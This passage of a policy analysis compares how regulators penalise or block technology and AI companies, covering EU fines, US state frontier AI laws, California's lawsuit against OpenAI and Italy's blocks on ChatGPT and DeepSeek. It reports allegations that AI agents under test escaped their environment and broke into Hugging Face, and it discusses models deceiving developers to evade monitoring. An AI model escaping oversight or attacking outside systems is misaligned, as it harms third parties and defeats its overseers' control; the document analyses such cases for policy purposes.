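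Google's 2026 DMA penalty consists of two fines, €460 million for favoring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers, as Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports. Each is between 0.12% and 0.13% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. All four DMA fines on Apple, Meta and Google are therefore between 0.12% and 0.14% of revenue, although the offences and their durations differed. That may be a coincidence, but the Commission seems to have a standard rate of roughly one seventieth to one eightieth of the legal maximum.

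Such a rate may be too low to make a breach unprofitable. Cartel Damage Claims' *Commission Finds Apple in Violation of DMA* (2025) estimates that app developers could have avoided €154 million to €259 million a month in commissions if Apple had obeyed the law. Over 13 months that is €2.0 billion to €3.4 billion, or four to seven times the fine. The firm pursues damages claims, so it has an interest in a high figure, and it had to guess how many purchases would have stayed inside the App Store. If the estimate is roughly right, Apple gained more from the breach than it lost to the fine. A higher legal maximum would have made no difference, since the Commission could already have fined Apple up to €36 billion.

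Daily penalties are a stronger threat. Under the DMA, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day that it disobeys an order. For Apple, the maximum is about €49 million a day, so ten days at that rate would cost about as much as the original fine. The Commission gave Apple 60 days to change its terms, and Apple announced new ones as the deadline expired in June 2025.

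### Fines that companies have not yet paid

In Ireland, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. By April 2026 the Data Protection Commission had imposed fines of €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Most of that came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. The other payers were mainly public bodies, banks and small organizations. WhatsApp was still appealing a €225 million fine from August 2021. By September, the total imposed had reached about €4.5 billion and the amount paid was still barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

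Some appeals are still at an early stage. The regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, and two years later the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). Google went to the High Court in November 2026 over its €403 million fine for how it processed users' location data.

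TikTok's case moved faster. The regulator had fined the company half a billion euros over transfers of European users' data to China and ordered it to suspend them. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the fine but told the regulator to reconsider the suspension (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). Like a release block, the suspension order would stop an activity outright, and it proved harder to defend in court than the fine.

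Companies gain less by delaying payment to the Commission. Apple had three months to pay its DMA fine, and even if it appealed, it had to pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. Late payments accrue interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate. A legislature that wants fines to deter can adopt these payment rules without raising the fines.

The Commission's cases are slow too. It fined Google over Android in 2018, the EU's General Court cut the fine by 5% in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in July 2026. The newer laws were meant to be quicker, but the investigation of Google Search took 28 months from opening to fine (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026). A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period, so the eventual fine could punish the release of a model that nobody uses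 any more.

### Evidence that the fines deter

Cartels offer the best evidence, because economists can compare the fine with the extra money customers paid. Smuda (2014), in *Cartel Overcharges and the Deterrent Effect of EU Competition Law*, collected 191 estimates of overcharges in European markets. The median overcharge was 18.37% of the selling price and the mean was 20.7%. Smuda concluded that fines under the 2006 guidelines were too low to deter cartels.

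A rough calculation shows why. At the median overcharge, a six-year cartel gains about 110% of one year's sales. If the gravity percentage and the entry fee are both 17%, the fine is 119% of one year's sales, only slightly more than the gain. *Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European Union* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) estimates the chance of detection at about 13% a year, based on cartels the Commission had convicted. That is a 57% chance over six years, so by the formula in the previous section, the fine would have to be about 195% of annual sales to deter the cartel.

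This calculation leaves out sales lost to higher prices, damages paid to customers, and a cartel's ability to reconsider each year whether to continue. Allain, Boyer and colleagues modeled that yearly decision in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (2015) and found that a substantial share of the Commission's fines were high enough to deter. All of this research also relies on cartels that authorities caught. Nobody can observe the cartels that fines prevented, and cartels that escaped detection may have been more profitable than those caught.

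For data protection, the better studies measure the effect of the law as a whole. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, that received visitors' data from each site. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the number fell by 15% for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 the total had returned to its earlier level, but sites still shared data with fewer advertising firms, which regulators examined most closely. This is consistent with companies responding to the punishment they expect and relaxing when it doesn't come. But the study had no direct measure of those expectations, and the first very large GDPR fines came later.

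Individual cases show what companies did when they faced a fine, but not what they would have done otherwise. Meta replaced the advertising model at issue in its DMA case in November 2024, five months before the Commission fined it, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. Google told the Commission in March 2025, a year into the investigation, that it had made no further changes to its search measures. X proposed corrective measures after its fine. The Commission accepted them in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026), while X continued to fight the fine in court.

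The order to change its business seems to have mattered more to Meta than the €200 million fine. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the decision amounted to a multi-billion-dollar tariff and would force the company to offer an inferior service, according to iClarified's *EU Fines Apple €500 Million for Violating DMA Anti-Steering Rules*. In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, Barczentewicz criticizes the Commission for being willing to disregard such losses.

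The DSA cases are the closest precedent for frontier AI rules because the DSA lets regulators punish a company for assessing its own risks badly. After a €200 million fine, the online marketplace Temu agreed to carry out a risk analysis specific to its platform and to use reliable metrics to check whether its precautions work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. In December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam advertisements properly. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports, so Meta had filed the required documents for years before the regulator formally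 objected to their quality.

### Products that reached Europe late

Technology companies argue that European law delays useful products or keeps them out. Several AI products did arrive late. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, after the Irish regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. Google released Bard in the EU a month later. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from EU users that year, saying that the DMA's requirement to work with rivals' products could endanger privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Apple gave a similar reason for withholding live translation through its AirPods earphones in September 2025, and introduced it in the EU that December.

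Meta went further with a model whose weights it published. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The license for the vision models that followed in September excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. At the Irish regulator's request, Meta had also paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. When it went ahead in May 2025, the regulator noted that Meta had added clearer notices and an easier way to object, so the delay gave users some protection.

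Regulators dispute the companies' explanation. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called Apple's 2024 announcement a stunning declaration that its AI was another way of disabling competition. When Apple called for the DMA's repeal in September 2025, the Commission replied that it had no intention of repealing the law and that Apple had contested every part of it. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Companies put pressure on legislators to weaken a law when they blame it for a delay, and unfinished translation or engineering work may also contribute to the delay.

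The size of the possible fine could contribute to these delays, because the ceiling is based on worldwide revenue, while a company that stays out of Europe loses only European sales. Suppose a company earns 8% of its revenue in the EU. A fine of 10% of worldwide revenue would exceed its EU revenue for a full year, so even a small risk of the maximum could justify waiting. Actual DMA fines of about 0.13% of revenue make that fear look excessive. The companies mostly attribute the delays to what the laws require, such as opening features to rivals, so a fixed penalty backed by the same orders might have caused similar delays.

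Products that small companies never release may matter more than a large company's well-publicized late launch. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. The study can't separate fear of fines from the cost of complying, and some of the apps that left may have been the intrusive ones that legislators wanted to stop.

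### Pressure from Washington

Most of the largest fines fall on American companies, and the US government treats them as a trade dispute. *EU hits Apple with €500m fine over app store restrictions* (Singsit, 2025) reports that the US government called the 2025 fine on Apple "economic extortion". Engadget's *Apple and Meta hit with first fines* mentions reports that political concerns had delayed the decisions, and PocketGamer.biz (2025) mentions reports that fear of retaliation had kept Apple's fine down. In its published reasons, the Commission cites only legal factors, such as the newness of the law.

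US pressure grew after the EU fined X in December 2025. Later that month the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to support X's case at the General Court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to legislate to protect its citizens and was ready to defend the fine.

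The Commission has continued to fine companies despite political pressure. In July 2026 it imposed its largest DSA fine so far, €550 million, on the Chinese-owned marketplace AliExpress (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). Three days later it fined Google €890 million under the DMA, despite the prospect of new US tariffs (Euronews, 2026, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*). Political pressure may help explain why the fines stay so far below the ceilings. A European regulator that wanted to fine an American AI developer 5% of its revenue would have to expect the same pressure, even if the breach were clear.

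## US state laws with fixed penalties and no power to block

California and New York have both enacted frontier AI laws with penalties of at most $3 million per violation. Neither law gives anyone the power to block a release. Both legislatures had earlier passed stronger bills. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to weaken it.

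### The bill that would have barred dangerous releases

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers.

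The bill's most important rule barred developers from offering a covered model to customers or the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The rule also applied to internal use, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

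The developer would have judged the risk first, without needing an official's approval before release, and an attorney general who disagreed could have asked a court for an injunction. To stop a release, the attorney general would therefore have needed to learn of the danger beforehand.

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk." Critics said developers could not predict what a court would accept, especially when someone else's misuse caused the harm. Supporters replied that negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care without listing every precaution. Both were partly right. Courts can decide what counts as reasonable for a truck driver because they have heard thousands of crash cases, but no court has ruled on how much testing is enough for a frontier model.

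SB 1047 based its largest fines on training cost, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. Amendments in August 2024 limited these fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could still have sought an injunction before either occurred.

A fine based on the cost of computing power can apply to a developer that keeps its model internal or gives the weights away, and moving the laboratory into a subsidiary wouldn't lower it. Suppose Company B, the smaller of the two hypothetical developers from the section on deterrence, spent $300 million on computing power. Its maximum fine for a first violation would be 10% of that, or $30 million. This is twice what it would face under a 3% revenue ceiling, but still far below the $200 million needed to deter it. If Company A spent $2 billion, its maximum fine would be $200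 million, or 5% of the $4 billion needed to deter it.

The method also weakens over time. As training becomes more efficient, a model with a given ability costs less to produce, so the maximum fine falls even though the model is no less dangerous. A developer that trained its model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one would also face a smaller fine than the stronger model's developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also said it ignored how people used a model and would apply the same strict standards to basic tasks and critical decisions. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

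Wiener replied that the veto left companies free to build an extremely powerful technology without any binding restrictions. Supporters of the bill defended its focus on the largest models, arguing that these tend to acquire dangerous abilities first and that legislators could deal with smaller ones later. The objection about use is weak for the harms the bill covered, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous whether that person reaches it through laboratory software or a homework app.

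Newsom's later decisions also weaken those two objections. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and likewise takes no account of how customers use a model. The two bills differ mainly in what they demanded. SB 53 followed a report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. The report treated transparency as the key to better safety research. His concern about evidence is harder to dismiss, because under SB 1047 a court would have needed a way to tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one.

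### How New York dropped its release ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These penalties are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest newly trained model it covered.

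Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that they enacted in 2026. The amendments removed the release ban, cut the penalties by 90% and replaced much of the text with language close to SB 53. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can sue for penalties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 did.

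The Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill, SB 315, by June 2026. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws.

| Law or bill | Bans dangerous releases | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | 10% of training cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
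| RAISE Act, as amended | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 53 | No | $1 million |
| SB 315, as passed | No | $3 million for later violations |

SB 315 goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. According to CSIS, New York's first draft required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement because of fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it.

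An audit raises the chance of discovering a violation, but penalties this low would not deter Company A even if discovery were certain. Audits under SB 315 would matter more for what customers, investors and other authorities learned from them.

All three states could lose these powers if Congress overrides state laws on the development of AI models.

### What counts as a violation

SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow their own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a court sets the amount according to how serious the violation was. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies, so Company B would pay nothing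 at exactly $500 million.

These rules can let a dangerous release go unpunished. A developer's framework might permit release once outside experts have reviewed the model, whatever they find. If the experts conclude that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the developer can publish that conclusion accurately, release the model, and still have done everything its framework requires. Another developer that forgets to publish a report on time commits a violation, even if its model is harmless. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue the first developer.

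The laws restrict a developer's choices by requiring it to provide the safeguards it has promised. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that a framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, protective measures, the security of the model's weights, and decisions about internal use as well as release. But the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes any material change within 30 days.

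An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it had complied because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and a developer that writes its own rules can benefit from such ambiguity.

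SB 53's definition of a reportable incident leaves another gap. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers without killing or injuring anyone may fall outside both categories. Future of Privacy Forum notes that a federal draft from June 2026 would drop the actual-harm requirement but also leave out the category for deceptive models.

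How courts would count violations is also uncertain. The federal draft treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation and caps penalties at $1 million a day. The state laws contain no such clear limit, so a state might be able to penalize several violations on the same day. Even then, California would have to prove 4,000 separate violations of SB 53 and obtain the maximum penalty for each to reach the $4 billion that would deter Company A.

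### The case for modest fixed penalties

A fixed penalty is more predictable than a percentage of revenue. A developer can read the maximum in the statute without working out which subsidiaries count or whether its cloud business will increase the fine. This helps it decide how much to spend on compliance, but also makes it easier to budget for the penalty instead of complying.

Low penalties also reduce what a regulator's mistakes cost companies. If Company A sees a 5% chance that a court will wrongly find one violation of SB 53, its expected loss is at most $50,000, compared with at most $250 million under a 10% revenue ceiling. It therefore has little reason to delay a useful model to do extra paperwork. This argument is strongest when rules are new and officials have little experience, as was the case in California in 2026. A company may also find it easier to pay $1 million than to fight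 the penalty, whereas the companies fined hundreds of millions of euros in Ireland have spent years in court.

Another argument concerns concealment. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken its framework in a way that it must also report. Let F be the fine for the breach, H the extra fine for hiding it, and p the chance that the state discovers a hidden breach. Reporting costs F, while hiding costs p × (F + H) on average. A company that cares only about fines will report if

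H ≥ F × (1 − p) / p.

If the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine for hiding a breach has to be three times the fine for the breach itself to remove the financial incentive to hide it. SB 53 sets the same $1 million ceiling for both, so a company could save money by hiding. But at the maximum penalties it would save only $500,000 on average, which is very little compared with the scandal if an employee spoke out. If legislators raised Company A's fine for the breach to $5 billion but left the fine for hiding it at $1 million, hiding would save the company about $3.75 billion on average. Large fines for dangerous conduct can therefore encourage concealment unless the law punishes concealment much more heavily than the conduct itself.

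Penalties for breaking a framework also affect what companies write in it. A developer that might lose 10% of its revenue for missing a promised test has a strong reason to promise fewer tests, or to promise only "appropriate" ones. A $1 million penalty gives it less reason to be vague. Specific promises are useful while governments are still learning from the frameworks which precautions work.

These arguments support low penalties for late reports, unclear documents and minor departures from a framework. They are much weaker when a developer knowingly releases a model after its own tests have shown severe danger, because the regulator is less likely to be mistaken. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for both kinds of conduct, which leaves general law to deal with the worst cases.

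### What California is seeking from OpenAI

California relied on general laws that were not written with AI in mind in its first major case over the testing of frontier models. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two statutes on its title page. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers a whole community.

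The case alleges both deception and danger. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from those models and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI failed to provide the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework. That alleged failure resembles the broken promises that SB 53 penalizes.

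Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also asking for abatement of the nuisance and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information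 and a few dozen redacted communications.

If other laboratories have had similar failures, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. It would help less against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

### What general law adds to a fixed penalty

The Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalty is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many more violations under it. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $400,000 for the two defendants together. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint describes roughly 17,600 separate actions by the attacking agents, and counting each of those would bring the maximum to $88 million. If the court instead counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, the total could reach billions of dollars.

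California courts have accepted high violation counts before. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the state won penalties of $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. The court in that case could count brochures and other communications, but it is less obvious how to count violations when a company fails to supervise thousands of software agents.

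The Unfair Competition Law also requires courts to consider the defendant's assets and net worth when setting the penalty, so a judge can penalize a large company more heavily than a small one for the same conduct, with no percentage ceiling. The law's remedies are added to those in other statutes unless the legislature has provided otherwise. A developer could therefore lose more than SB 53's $1 million.

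The claim for profits targets the gain from the violation directly, but losing that gain deters only a company that is sure to be caught. The claim may also recover little here, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was not selling. California would have to show how much OpenAI earned or saved by testing with weak safeguards, perhaps by estimating what better monitoring would have cost.

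The injunction could affect OpenAI more than any of these payments. A judge could require continuous monitoring, outside checks or better isolation of test environments, and could in principle forbid certain tests until the company had met those conditions. The Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against companies that plan to break it but have not yet done so, so a state might use it to prevent a release. The attorney general would have to show that the release itself was unlawful, unfair or deceptive, which is harder than showing that a model is dangerous.

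Public officials have an advantage when they ask for such an order early in a case. Under a 1983 California Supreme Court decision, if a statute authorizes injunctions and an agency will probably win its case under that statute, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A company can overcome the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. A frontier developer would try to show that a long delay while competing with its rivals meets that standard.

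Lawsuits are slow compared with the AI development they are meant to control. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and he sued almost four months after the disclosure. By then, according to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI had paused and resumed training of its most capable models.

Nuisance law could add a duty to pay for repairs. In an earlier California case, courts ordered paint manufacturers to fund the removal of lead paint from homes, and the companies settled for $305 million. For AI, the equivalent might be paying to find and fix the computer systems that escaped agents had entered. But courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it considered nuisance law unsuited to the marketing of a lawful product. The attack on Hugging Face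 is arguably closer to a traditional nuisance because it intruded on someone else's property, but California still has to prove a continuing danger to the public.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, but private parties who have lost money or property can seek injunctions under a general statute, the Unfair Competition Law. Four nonprofits did so a few days before Bonta, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, so OpenAI's objection to being singled out doesn't apply to their case.

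The two lawsuits use the companies' public statements in opposite ways. Bonta argues that OpenAI was too reassuring about its safeguards. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs rely on the companies' warnings, including a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If both arguments succeed, a developer could be sued for playing down a danger or for admitting it and carrying on. Lawyers might then advise companies to publish as little as SB 53 allows.

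Other states have similar statutes with higher penalties. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT under its consumer protection law and several other legal theories. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and is suing chief executive Sam Altman as well as five OpenAI companies. A personal judgment could influence an executive who would regard a $1 million corporate penalty as a minor expense. Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot. A developer that sells throughout the United States could face dozens of such cases, each with its own judge and way of counting violations, so its total exposure would be far harder to predict than the maximum penalties in the frontier AI laws suggest.

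## Italy's block on ChatGPT and China's approval before launch

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT ten days after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. China does not let companies offer a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted it. In the terms used earlier, Italy issued an agency order and China runs an approval regime. Neither government was mainly worried about catastrophic risk, but unlike California and New York, both have experience stopping AI services.

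### How one official stopped ChatGPT

The GDPR lets the Italian authority, the Garante, limit or ban the processing of personal data. On 30 March the Garante used this power to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't serve registered users without processing their data, so OpenAI had to close the service there. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI cut off Italian users itself.

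The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the other members ratified it on 8 April. OpenAI had 60 days to appeal in court, but the service was back in about 30 days. Disobeying the order carried a prison sentence of three months to two years, as well as a GDPR fine.

In the order, the Garante (2023) cited press reports and its own check. It concluded that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, and produced inaccurate information about individuals. OpenAI also failed to check that users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms. An official could confirm much of this by reading the privacy policy and opening an account. A safety regulator would rarely have such strong evidence so soon, because finding out whether a model can help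 an amateur make a pathogen takes expert testing.

### What OpenAI did to get back online

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and its executives spoke to the authority by video two days later. On 11 April the authority set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the block would end when it did.

Those seven mostly required OpenAI to inform people and give them choices about their data. OpenAI had to explain how it trained on personal data and let people object, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It had to correct false statements about people on request, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer cite its contract with users as grounds for training on their conversations. Italian users also had to state their age before using ChatGPT.

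To meet the remaining conditions, OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. The Garante's four-week block in Italy led OpenAI to make some changes across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI gave more information to European users and non-users, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a form that let all European users keep their conversations out of training.

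None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model or make it more accurate, and the age check accepted whatever age a user typed in. A regulator that blocked a model for helping hackers would need changes to the model or its safeguards, which take longer to make and are harder to verify than a new privacy notice.

The Garante also lost much of its bargaining power when the service reopened. It later found that OpenAI had not run the media campaign it had ordered, a finding OpenAI contested in court. If the Garante was right, OpenAI met the conditions for reopening but neglected one that was due afterwards. Regulators should therefore require the most important changes before lifting a block.

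### Why the later fine failed

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the regulator accused the company of training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and of failing to inform people properly. The regulator also penalized OpenAI for not notifying it of the March 2023 leak and for lacking age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

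OpenAI never had to pay the fine. In March 2025 a Rome court suspended it on condition that the company guarantee the full amount, and a year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers to that country's regulator for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its base. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent its open case to Ireland, as other authorities did.

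The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land (2026) notes that this question now falls, at least in principle, to the Irish regulator. That regulator has collected very little of the fines it has imposed on large technology companies.

The judge pointed out that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures, which the GDPR limits to three months. The Garante could therefore block a chatbot temporarily in an emergency, even if only Ireland could fine its developer. The EU could divide enforcement for frontier models the same way, letting each country act quickly on a danger while one authority takes longer to decide on punishment.

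### When a developer denies that the law applies

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the company how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante imposed a block on 30 January (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It objected that DeepSeek's privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, that the company stored data in China, and that it had no representative in the EU.

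DeepSeek only partly obeyed. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the app stayed out of the stores, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website still worked in Italy. The legal power and the criminal penalty were the same as in the ChatGPT case. But OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe and negotiated within days, while DeepSeek had no staff or assets in Italy that the Garante could easily reach. When a foreign developer doesn't cooperate, a government has to rely on app stores, internet providers and payment companies to carry out its order.

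Another Italian regulator, the competition authority, made more progress with smaller demands. The authority, which also protects consumers, investigated whether DeepSeek had properly warned users about false answers. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that DeepSeek agreed to adapt its chatbot for Italian users and report on its progress within 120 days, and could be fined up to €10 million if it failed. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told the newspaper that changes to the interface and terms were relatively easy, while technical improvements were harder to guarantee. Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral and a Turkish company also made binding commitments.

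### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

The block on ChatGPT came without warning and applied to only one country, so economists could estimate its effect by comparing Italians with similar people elsewhere. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They found that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization became about 50% less likely to publish a new software release in the first two working days after the block began, but that the effect then disappeared.

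That striking figure is based on rare events, since only 2.4% of these developers published a release on a typical day. In the Italian sample, the drop amounts to about a dozen fewer developers publishing a release each day. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change, and neither did developers who listed no organization.

A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It compared four working days before the block with four after it and found no significant effect on total output, though Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or other task). Developers with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, became more productive. They were about 8% more likely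 to produce anything on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that early versions of ChatGPT gave beginners code with errors they could not easily spot, though they accept that the chatbot may simply have distracted people. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the block, estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% over a short period. The results differ partly because the studies count different activities. All of them measure the effect of losing a 2023 chatbot while programmers could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Blocking a model that companies had built into their daily work would probably do more harm.

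Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated its effect on searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On an index from 0 to 100, searches were 52 points higher than expected without the block on the first working day, and 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by nearly 10%. The economists could not observe VPN use directly. A block like Italy's can keep a service out of schools and out of offices, where many employers forbid VPNs, but a hacker who wants a dangerous model will get past it in minutes.

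The largest estimated cost of the block was in the stock market. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed ones. The study also used matched companies elsewhere in Europe for comparison, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

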